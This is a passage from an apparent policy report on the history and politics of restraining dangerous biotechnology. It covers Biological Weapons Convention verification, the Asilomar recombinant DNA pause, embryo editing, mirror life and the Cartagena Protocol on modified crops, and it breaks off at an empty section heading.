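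Vaynman and Volpe would expect this kind of deception, where a weapons programme is hidden inside an industry that looks civilian. But inspectors can sometimes detect it. Iraq had to accept UN inspections after its defeat in 1991. In 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological weapons, after inspectors found that it had bought far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could have used. The inspectors got some of their best evidence from purchase records, but they needed four years and powers that an undefeated state would be unlikely to grant.

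### The protocol that failed

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, members of the convention began to negotiate a binding protocol on compliance. The talks, in a body called the Ad Hoc Group, lasted from 1995 to 2001 and moved slowly. In March 1997 the group had 38 new working papers before it and was still discussing how to structure a legally binding instrument (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997).

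By the spring of 2001 the chair had completed a draft. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to some of them, and it would have created an organisation to investigate suspected violations. In July the United States rejected the draft and said that further drafting would not make it acceptable. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States also feared that it would weaken export controls. The negotiations stopped, and in December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate.

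Two of these objections closely match Vaynman and Volpe's constraints. The Americans thought the inspections were too weak to catch a determined cheat and too intrusive for their own companies and laboratories. If both objections were right, no version of the protocol could have satisfied them, because strengthening the inspections would have made them more intrusive.

### The working group set up in 2022

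Members did not seriously return to verification until their 2022 review conference, which set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers specific and effective measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group, which decides by consensus, had planned to finish in December 2025, but according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the session closed without a final report.

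The BWC Working Group's latest completed session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes how the session started badly, with delegations reopening paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. By the end they had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. That figure overstates their progress, because all of the agreement is provisional until the whole report passes and the remaining text includes disputes that have lasted for decades.

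If members adopt the draft report, they will create another working group, open to all of them, to keep discussing what a verification system might cover. The United Nations transcript of the talks records a compromise under which the group would consider prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. Delegations accepted almost all of this part of the text, but the American delegation raised questions about the phrase "legally binding" on the first day, and the diplomat leading the verification talks still listed the issue among the difficulties on the fourth.

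The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's notice of the next session (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). The report would then go to a review conference in 2027. The chair has warned that decisions that only start a new process might have no effect until the following conference, in 2032.

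In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how it would work. Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session do not mention the proposal. Delegations did much of that week's work behind closed doors, so the omission does not prove that the United States has dropped it.

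Such a system could help with detection by using software to compare a country's declarations with trade records, scientific publications and satellite images. The Iraqi case suggests that purchases alone can reveal a lot. The system would help less with disclosure, because if it needed data from inside companies and defence laboratories, governments would object much as they objected to inspectors. They would also have to trust whoever built it.

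### Technical and political causes

The wide use of biology in industry makes commercial secrecy an obstacle to inspections, but the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that negotiators can manage this obstacle when governments want a treaty enough. The chemical industry is at least as widespread and also has trade secrets. Its companies pressed for limits on inspections under the convention, and governments found terms that both sides could accept. Biotechnology firms may have more to lose from a single visit, since a competitor could learn a lot from one organism or process.

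Biodefence, meaning research on protection against biological weapons, is harder to check because some of it closely resembles the work that the convention forbids, and because a government has reason to hide what it learns about its own weaknesses. In September 2001, two months after the United States rejected the protocol, *The New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence projects that some experts thought came close to the limits of the ban. The resemblance is technical, but governments decide how much of this research to do and how much to keep secret.

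The dispute over export controls is almost wholly political. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, and exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. Guthrie calls the wider dispute over trade restrictions probably the most challenging issue before the working group. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, also describes transfer controls as deeply contested. A perfect method of verification would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about who should have access to the technology. Rabitz found the same division between countries with strong and weak biotechnology sectors in the rules on synthetic biology.

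The pattern of support in 2001 also suggests that politics played a part. European countries with large pharmaceutical industries faced much the same technical problems as the United States, and most of them wanted to finish the protocol. Their support may have carried little risk, since some could expect the United States to refuse. The objectors have changed since then. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions before August 2026, although his reports also show the United States resisting several passages.

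A reliable verification system would expose a well-hidden programme without revealing much else. Technical causes therefore explain why nobody has designed one better than they explain why the convention has no system at all. Declarations and occasional visits would miss some violations but make cheating harder, and members have had a draft of such a scheme since 2001.

It is uncertain how much harm the lack of a verification system has done. Guthrie notes that biological weapons have not spread as many commentators feared, and he gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. Military doubts about the weapons probably helped too. If those doubts fade as biology advances, states will have stronger reasons to cheat, and a ban that depends on restraint will be less effective.

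For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. According to CBW Events, some delegates in Geneva have begun to think along similar lines and wonder whether another forum would serve better if the working group fails. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Investigators of an attack would not need routine access to every vaccine factory, but they would arrive after people had fallen ill. A rule on use also would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building its stockpile.

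## Restraint begun by researchers: recombinant DNA, edited embryos and mirror life

In 1974, two years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments. They had no treaty or legal authority behind them, but as far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. Within two years the pause had led to government guidelines. Biologists have since tried to restrain research on edited human embryos, with mixed results, and on mirror life, which no one can make yet.

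### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By the early 1970s, several groups were planning to put genes from viruses and animals into bacteria, usually *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a laboratory accident might spread a harmful gene. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the biochemist Paul Berg chaired the committee that did so.

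The committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For other work with animal DNA, the committee asked only for careful thought. It conceded that it had few data and that nobody had demonstrated the potential risk it was worried about.

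The letter also contained a plan for ending the pause. Its signatories asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists who agreed to wait therefore knew roughly how long the pause would last and who would write the guidelines that followed it.

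The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the 1974 moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and says it was universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. Time's *DOOMSDAY* mentions an earlier case of self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The 1974 letter instead limited the experiments themselves. No one could know whether the moratorium was universally observed, because the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, its disguised weapons programme, in the same years, and outsiders had no way to find out what its laboratories were doing.

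### Matching containment to risk

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The National Library of Medicine puts the number of scientists at 150, and Time puts it at 134. The scientists had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, how to do the work safely.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead behind suitable barriers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out the principles that containment should be an essential part of each experiment's design and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It then describes four levels of containment.

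| Level of risk | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Normal practice in a clinical laboratory, such as lab coats and prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be much more harmful or harder to treat | Access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
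| Moderate | Organisms that may well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, and bacteria with a reduced ability to multiply outside |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

The weakened bacteria allowed people who disagreed about the danger to reach an agreement. Nobody at Asilomar could say how harmful a given recombinant organism would be, but the question was less urgent if the organism would die outside the laboratory. The participants thought such bacteria could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, though they wanted scientists to test this before relying on it.

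The organisers listed the experiments that stayed off limits: work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. They described their risk ratings as interim and expected to revise them up or down. They also proposed annual meetings, some international, to reassess the hazards, and acknowledged that many of these might turn out smaller than feared.

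### From a pause to a condition of funding

The participants at Asilomar could not force anyone to follow their advice, and they asked individual scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes. A British working party had already reported to Parliament in January 1975, and the NIH had set up the advisory committee the letter had asked for.

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Like the Asilomar recommendations, they matched four levels of physical containment and several grades of weakened bacteria to the risk of each experiment, but they were stricter in several respects. They were not law, but a university that accepted NIH money had to follow them, and few American biology departments could manage without it. The NIH could also penalize researchers for work done abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used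 recombinant DNA on patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew part of his funding.

Other governments copied the rules without a treaty. Britain set up its own advisory group in 1976 and in 1978 began requiring researchers to notify the authorities of experiments. Most other countries with research in the field adopted the American rules, the British ones or a mixture. Copying was fairly easy because their scientists had attended the same meeting and wanted to do the same experiments.

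The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years. Tests had shown that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and nobody had traced an illness to recombinant DNA. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. Members of Congress had meanwhile proposed bills to make the guidelines law and extend them to private companies, but none passed. Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to follow the guidelines, and most said they did.

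This history fits poorly with Rabitz's argument that early soft law tends to persist. The NIH guidelines began as soft advice and changed quickly, probably because the drafters had labelled the risk ratings as temporary and a single agency had the authority and staff to revise them. But the changes all went in the direction that scientists and the new biotechnology companies wanted. It is much less clear that the NIH could have tightened the rules as quickly if the experiments had proved dangerous and an industry had already depended on them.

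### Why the pause held

Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and the people who ran some of the most important ones signed the letter. It cites published or unpublished results by four of the signatories, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness. The signatories accepted the same delay they asked of others. In such a small field, a scientist who ignored the delay would also have found it hard to hide the experiments, since the point of doing them was to publish the results.

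Most of these laboratories also depended on the same few sources of money. The NIH and the National Science Foundation, the two largest American public funders of basic biology, paid for the Asilomar project, according to a note in a reprint of the *Summary Statement*. Researchers who ignored the pause would have annoyed the people who decided on their future grants.

Companies had little at stake yet. The participants at Asilomar noted that the techniques had no practical applications so far, although they expected some. But Stanford University and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. If Berg's committee had written its letter three years later, some of its members would have had to consider their investors' interests.

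The pause also covered only two types of experiment and lasted just about seven months, so most scientists lost little by waiting. Nobody knows whether it would have lasted for five years, or whether scientists would have agreed to it without a date for the meeting. Citing 1974 as a precedent for a long or open-ended pause therefore goes some way beyond the evidence.

### A narrow agenda

Critics of Asilomar usually say that the scientists set the agenda and limited it to questions they could answer themselves. They discussed laboratory accidents but left out biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and whether the public wanted the research at all. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

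The expertise was narrow even on safety. The organisers admitted that the molecular biologists who made recombinant DNA did not usually study how bacteria infect people or survive in the environment, and that they would need help from scientists who did. Because the meeting was about the escape of bacteria, those scientists arguably should have been involved from the start.

Berg later defended the agenda by saying that the participants had four days to decide whether the pause should end, and that a debate on weapons or human genetics could have used up all the time without settling anything. Lawyers and journalists attended, so the meeting was not entirely closed. In 1976 the public got a say in at least one city, Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and a panel of residents without expertise in the field spent several months on the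 question. The panel recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards.

This is a reasonable defence of a four-day meeting. The Cambridge panel even suggests that wider participation would have changed the safety rules little. It would have mattered more for the subjects the organisers set aside, where people disagreed about values as well as facts. One of those subjects, whether scientists should change genes that children inherit, became urgent forty years later.

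### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change to later generations. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In 2015 a Chinese team reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

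UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium on heritable editing in October 2015, as NDTV reported. The committee would have allowed changes to a patient's genes for medical reasons as long as descendants did not inherit them, and it warned of renewed eugenics, according to UN News (2015). That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. They supported laboratory research and avoided the word "moratorium".

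The summit took a similar approach to Asilomar but lacked most of its procedures. It set no date for a decision and named nobody to judge whether the conditions had been met. There is no agreed test for a broad consensus in society, whereas a laboratory can test whether a weakened bacterium survives in the gut. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, which some critics thought weakened the earlier statement.

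In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He said he had tried to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 (Hunt 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). The court had to convict him of practising medicine illegally, because China's 2003 rules against using edited embryos for reproduction carried no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, such use has been a specific offence in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

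The conditions that had supported the 1974 pause were mostly absent. Many laboratories and fertility clinics had the necessary skills by 2018. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, so he had less to fear from a funder. He also worked in secret until after the births. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and one knew of the pregnancy months in advance, but none of them spoke out publicly, and they had no obvious place to report it.

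The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee after the announcement and published a governance framework in 2021. The committee recommended an international registry of research, a confidential way to report concerns, and cooperation between countries when scientists or patients travel to avoid the law. These proposals address weaknesses in the earlier system, but WHO cannot compel a country to adopt them, and someone who plans to break the rules will not register the project. The only binding treaty on the subject is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which bans changes to the genes of descendants. About thirty European countries have joined it, but Britain, China and the United States have not.

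### What the norm prevented

The norm against heritable editing did not prevent the births in China, but it may have prevented others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to edit embryos and implant them, and the health ministry called this premature. There is no public record that he proceeded, and nobody has confirmed a birth from an edited embryo outside He Jiankui's experiment. A secret birth is possible, and some of the restraint may reflect doubts about whether the technique would work.

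The norm's effect is also hard to separate from the law's. Hunt counts 70 countries with laws against heritable editing, and doctors in those countries have reason to refrain whatever their colleagues think. The norm probably helped to produce some of these laws. On its own, it seems to restrain people who value their standing among scientists, but to do little to stop a researcher who expects to be admired once the edited babies are healthy.

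According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, reporters identified three American start-ups in 2025 that were considering pregnancies with edited embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Undark also quotes an estimate by Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Gene therapies for patients often cost millions. If Harrington is roughly right, many clinics could afford to offer embryo editing.

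Origin has so far tested its editing tools on cells, including stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. Tie told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she wants to produce enough evidence to change the law. Since 2015, Congress has used a clause in the annual spending bill to forbid the Food and Drug Administration to consider proposals for embryo-editing trials. Congress could lift the ban fairly easily by leaving the clause out. The law professor Alta Charo told NPR that she worries about patients travelling to countries with looser rules, which they could do even while the American ban remains.

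The techniques have also improved. Hunt describes two studies from 2026 in which researchers changed single letters of DNA in human embryos much more precisely than before. One American specialist who had considered the idea hopeless six years earlier now thinks it could work. Safety was the objection that people with different values could most easily share, and as it weakens, the agreement that rested on it may weaken too. The question of societal consensus from 2015 is still unanswered.

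In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Most of their members work on treatments whose genetic changes are not inherited, so a pause would affect them little, while a scandal could damage their work. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge similarly told NPR he was concerned that Origin might rush into a mistake and set back the whole field. A moratorium with an end date also avoids one defect of the 2015 statement. It still relies on national regulators for enforcement, and would not by itself stop a company from moving to a country without a ban.

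### A warning before the technology exists

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and natural organisms use almost only one form of each. Mirror life would use only the opposite forms, and none exists yet. Scientists already make individual mirror molecules, and few people object to them. These molecules may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

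In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade both the immune systems of people, animals and plants and the predators that keep natural bacteria in check. They argued that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes the accompanying technical report as the first in-depth assessment of the risks.

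Some of the signatories were giving up their own plans, as Berg and his colleagues had done. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant in 2019 for work towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, two scientists who had hoped to help create mirror life, changed their minds and joined the call for restrictions, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as professional jealousy.

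They may nevertheless be wrong about the danger. Asimov Press notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Experts at a British government roundtable in January 2025 pointed out that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at causing disease. According to the meeting notes, the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), nobody knows which effect would be stronger. The experts also thought many of the risks would remain poorly understood unless mirror life was created.

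This is the main difference from Asilomar, where scientists could start with weakened bacteria, learn from them and relax the rules. The American research organisation RAND argues that this approach would fail for mirror life, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reproduces the argument. The argument is persuasive if the danger is as great as the *Science* paper warns. But it also means that nobody should collect the most direct evidence for ending the pause, so the pause could last indefinitely even if the fears are exaggerated. Decisions about the pause will have to rely mostly on indirect evidence, from existing mirror molecules and from immunology.

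### What has followed the warning

Funders acted first. Several in the United States have said they will not fund research that aims to create mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid making it possible, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, took the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Refusing to fund research is close to how the NIH enforced its guidelines, but most of the field no longer depends on one agency, so a laboratory that loses American money may find it elsewhere.

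The scientists also organised a series of meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, and The Debrief reported a consensus that self-regulation would not be enough. Further meetings followed, including one at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the Russian-language site kz24.news. Few people at Asilomar would have endorsed the Paris conclusion, because many hoped good guidelines would keep legislators away.

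International bodies have so far offered only non-binding advice on mirror life. WHO recommends its existing voluntary framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. On 9 March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief, *Mirror Life*, calling for a dedicated global forum to define red lines and strengthen monitoring well before anyone can make a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*.

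The *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* at the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, is to propose where to put the limits and who should act on them. One of its four co-chairs heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen. The co-chairs serve as individuals, so his participation does not commit his government. His involvement may still be useful, since RAND recommends that the United States first build restraint with other leading scientific powers, above all China. RAND also warns that secrecy is impractical and that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the race it is meant to prevent.

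The hardest decision is at what stage of work towards a mirror organism restrictions should begin. A ban on only the finished organism is simple to state, but a laboratory could obey it while completing nearly all the preparatory work. An earlier limit leaves a wider safety margin but affects more useful research. The British roundtable wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce itself, and opposed a ban on the whole field because it would leave Britain less able to manage the risks. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* observes that there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

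There is probably time to create one, though estimates differ. WHO puts the ability to make mirror life at least a decade away, and participants in the British roundtable said at least decades. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, ten to 30 years. The Debrief reported that experts expect a mirror bacterium within the next decade, which makes a decade the longest wait instead of the shortest. According to the roundtable notes, a breakthrough could shorten the wait, so governments would be unwise to plan around the later dates.

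Commercial demand may also grow in that time. WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond scientific curiosity. The main practical reason to make mirror bacteria is that they could produce mirror molecules in bulk, but WHO expects chemical methods to supply enough for medicine. The British roundtable was less confident about supply because chemists cannot yet make some promising molecules on a large scale. Better chemical production would help preserve the restraint. If it stays too expensive, a drug company may eventually want the bacteria, and scientists who oppose them would face the kind of commercial pressure that Berg's committee largely avoided.

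## Rules written after sales began: modified crops and synthetic DNA

Seed companies and grain traders already had a lot at stake when governments began negotiating over genetically modified crops. American farmers started planting modified soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996, two decades after Asilomar. Modified crops covered about 1.7 million hectares worldwide that year and about 40 million by 1999, nearly all in the United States, Argentina and Canada. Most of the plants tolerated a weedkiller or produced an insecticide, and traders usually mixed the harvest with ordinary grain.

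Article 19 of the Convention on Biological Diversity had already obliged the parties to consider a protocol on the safe transfer of modified organisms, and in 1995 they decided to negotiate one, according to the convention's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements*. The working group first met in July 1996, the same year that large-scale planting began, but planting spread much faster than the negotiations progressed.

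### The failed meeting and the treaty of 2000

Governments planned to finish the protocol in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Six exporting countries, known as the Miami Group, opposed the compromise that most other delegations were ready to accept. Its members were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. They feared that importers would hold up grain shipments for months, and they wanted the treaty to preserve their rights under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

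Most developing countries wanted the right to refuse any modified organism, including grain meant only for eating. They had little biotechnology of their own and expected to bear the risks while exporters made the money. The European Union also wanted precautionary rules. Strict rules suited European consumers, who distrusted modified food, and European companies, which were behind their American competitors.

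The meeting ended without a treaty. The United States could not have joined one because it was not a party to the biodiversity convention, but it negotiated as an observer and helped block the text.

The delegates reconvened in Montreal and adopted the Cartagena Protocol on 29 January 2000. The exporters won a lighter procedure for bulk grain, and the importers won the right to refuse an organism before the science was settled. European food companies had already begun rejecting modified ingredients, which probably made a common procedure more attractive to exporters. The protocol entered into force in September 2003, after 50 ratifications. By then, farmers in 18 countries were growing modified crops on nearly 68 million hectares.

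### How an importer gives or refuses consent

The *Cartagena Protocol* (2000) requires an exporter to get the importing government's consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment. This procedure, called advance informed agreement, is the protocol's main mechanism and is set out in Articles 7 to 10. It covers modified seeds for planting and live modified fish, but not flour or oil, because they are no longer alive.

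Suppose a company wants to sell modified maize seed to a country that has never imported it. The company or its government first sends a written notification describing the plant, the modification, the intended use and any existing risk assessment. The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and say whether it will follow the protocol's procedure or its own law.

The next step is a risk assessment. Experts identify the plant's new traits, estimate how likely each is to cause harm in the local environment and how serious the harm would be, and advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. The importing government can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it, which matters to countries with few specialists.

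The importing government then has 270 days from the notification to approve the import, with or without conditions, or to refuse it. It can also ask for more information or extend the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions, and it may refuse even if the evidence of harm is uncertain. If it doesn't answer, the exporter cannot treat the silence as consent. This protects an understaffed ministry, but it also lets a government block a product indefinitely by not answering.

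Bulk commodities follow a lighter procedure under Article 11. When a government approves a crop for its domestic market, and the crop may be exported for food, feed or processing, it must post the decision in an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, within 15 days. Other governments can then restrict imports under their own laws. A developing country without such a law can announce that it will assess the risks of each new crop and make a decision within 270 days. Shipping documents originally had to state only that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

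A seed exporter has to wait for an answer from the importing government, but for bulk grain that government has to watch a database and act. Far more modified grain than modified seed crosses borders, so the strict procedure covers the smaller part of the trade. The distinction also depends on what people do with the grain. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize during a food shortage, partly because farmers might plant the kernels. Some of its neighbours accepted the maize on condition that it was milled first.

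### The exporters that stayed out

More than 170 parties have joined the Cartagena Protocol. Argentina and Canada signed but did not ratify it, Australia did not sign, and the United States has not joined the protocol's parent convention. Together, these four countries grow a large share of the world's modified crops. However, export interests do not fully explain who stayed out, since Brazil joined in 2003 and later became the second-largest grower.

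The absence of these exporters weakens the protocol less than one might expect, because an importing country controls its own border. In 2011 the Swiss company Syngenta began selling American farmers a modified maize that China had not approved. China started turning away shipments in late 2013, prices fell, and Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims by American farmers and grain companies. The United States had no obligations under the protocol, but its traders still needed China's approval. The protocol probably benefits poorer countries mainly by helping them set up the kind of approval system that China already had.

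Critics consider such systems excessive. *Risk appropriate science based innovation regulations* criticizes the continued growth in requirements despite fifty years of experience since Asilomar, and argues that countries that do not adopt modified crops run a greater risk of food insecurity. That experience is good evidence about the kinds of crop farmers have grown for decades, but much weaker evidence about organisms designed to spread through wild populations, which nobody has yet released.

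### What the WTO panel decided

In May 2003, four months before the protocol took effect, the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO complaint against the EU, then called the European Communities at the WTO. European authorities had stopped approving new modified crops, and six member states had banned crops that the EU had already approved. The case is known as *EC-Biotech*.

The panel reported in September 2006. It found that a general halt in approvals between 1999 and 2003 had caused "undue delay", and that the six countries had not based their bans on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether modified food was safe, and did not object to Europe having an approval system.

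The Europeans had asked the panel to interpret trade law in light of the Cartagena Protocol. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of other rules that apply "between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean every member of the WTO. Many members had not joined the protocol, so on that reading the panel had no duty to consider it. The panel could still have used the protocol like a dictionary, to help it interpret a term, but it saw no need to.

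A study group of the UN's International Law Commission criticised this reading. Hardly any environmental treaty includes all the WTO's members, so on the panel's reading a WTO panel would almost never have to take one into account. On a narrower reading, only the countries in the dispute would need to have joined the treaty. The result here would have been the same, because none of the three complainants was a party to the protocol. A dispute between two parties to the protocol would be a better test, but the *EC-Biotech* panel did not have to decide one.

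The protocol's negotiators had left the matter open. According to the preamble, the protocol does not change rights under existing agreements, but it is not subordinate to them either. Each side could cite the clause it preferred, and the panel had to deal with the contradiction six years later.

The exporters gained little from winning, because the panel could rule against a delay but could not make Europeans buy or plant the crops. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, but its farmers still grow very little modified maize and no other modified crop commercially. Since 2015, member states have been able to restrict cultivation on grounds other than safety, such as land-use policy.

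### Organisms that need no exporter

Advance informed agreement assumes that someone ships an organism and that a government can stop it at the border. A mosquito with a gene drive could fly across the border. If an organism is likely to cross on its own, the protocol requires the government to notify and consult its neighbours, but doesn't give them a veto.

*Gene Drives and the International Biodiversity Regime* (Rabitz, 2019) treats gene drives as directly relevant to the aims of both the convention and the protocol. A later study by Rabitz, *The international governance of gene drive organisms*, compares the protocol with what gene drives would need: risk assessment and authorisation before release, then monitoring and liability. It concludes that the existing institutions need reform. A supplementary protocol on liability was adopted in 2010 but did not enter into force until 2018, and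 far fewer countries have joined it than have joined the Cartagena Protocol.

The convention's parties addressed gene drives in 2018 in Egypt, at the conference where campaigners had asked for a moratorium. They called on governments to consider a release only after a scientifically sound, case-specific assessment, and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect. The decision covers experimental releases as well as commercial ones, so it applies at an earlier stage than most rules on modified crops did. But it isn't binding, and each government judges for itself whether its assessment is good enough.

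In 2000 the parties made a non-binding recommendation that governments not approve field tests of "terminator" seeds, which grow into plants with sterile seeds, until there was enough scientific evidence to justify the tests. Nobody has sold such seeds since. It's hard to give the decision much credit, though, because Monsanto, the company most closely associated with the seeds, had already promised in 1999, after protests from farmers and campaigners, not to commercialise them.

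### The conferences of 2024 and 2026

For a few years the parties tried to keep up with the science. In 2022 they assigned a group of experts from several disciplines to look regularly for new developments that may need rules, a process called horizon scanning. The group identified five priorities, including gene drives, self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, and the combination of synthetic biology with AI. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol also ordered guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive mosquitoes, but decided against similar guidance for modified fish.

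At the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties had to decide whether horizon scanning should continue and what to put in a plan for training and technology transfer. Third World Network, a campaign group that favours stricter rules, reported that countries still held opposing views when the talks on synthetic biology opened. The parties only "noted" the experts' work, left out the five priorities, and directed most of the next two years' effort to the training plan. They "welcomed" the voluntary guidance on mosquitoes and ordered no further guidance.

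According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), a 2024 decision under the convention created a new group to identify the benefits of synthetic biology and its possible positive and negative impacts. The group met in Montreal in May 2026. Its mandate still includes harms but gives more prominence to benefits than earlier decisions did.

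Delegates made little progress that summer in Nairobi. Third World Network reported that the draft decision from the scientific talks was still full of brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. O’Loughlin is on the other side of the debate, as a scientist at Target Malaria, which develops gene drive mosquitoes. Her *CBD SBSTTA-28* describes five days of talks on the training plan and on how to assess new technologies. The committee on implementation also sent recommendations on synthetic biology and on the protocol's performance to the October conference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026).

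In Yerevan, Armenia, that October, states adopted decisions on synthetic biology and risk assessment, two of nearly 50 listed in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Governments approved all the major texts, unlike in Cali, where the talks ran so late that too few delegations remained to take decisions. They argued mostly about money. The guide to the key outcomes in Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) has no heading for synthetic biology. The next conference is in Quito in 2028.

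### Why the rules failed to adapt

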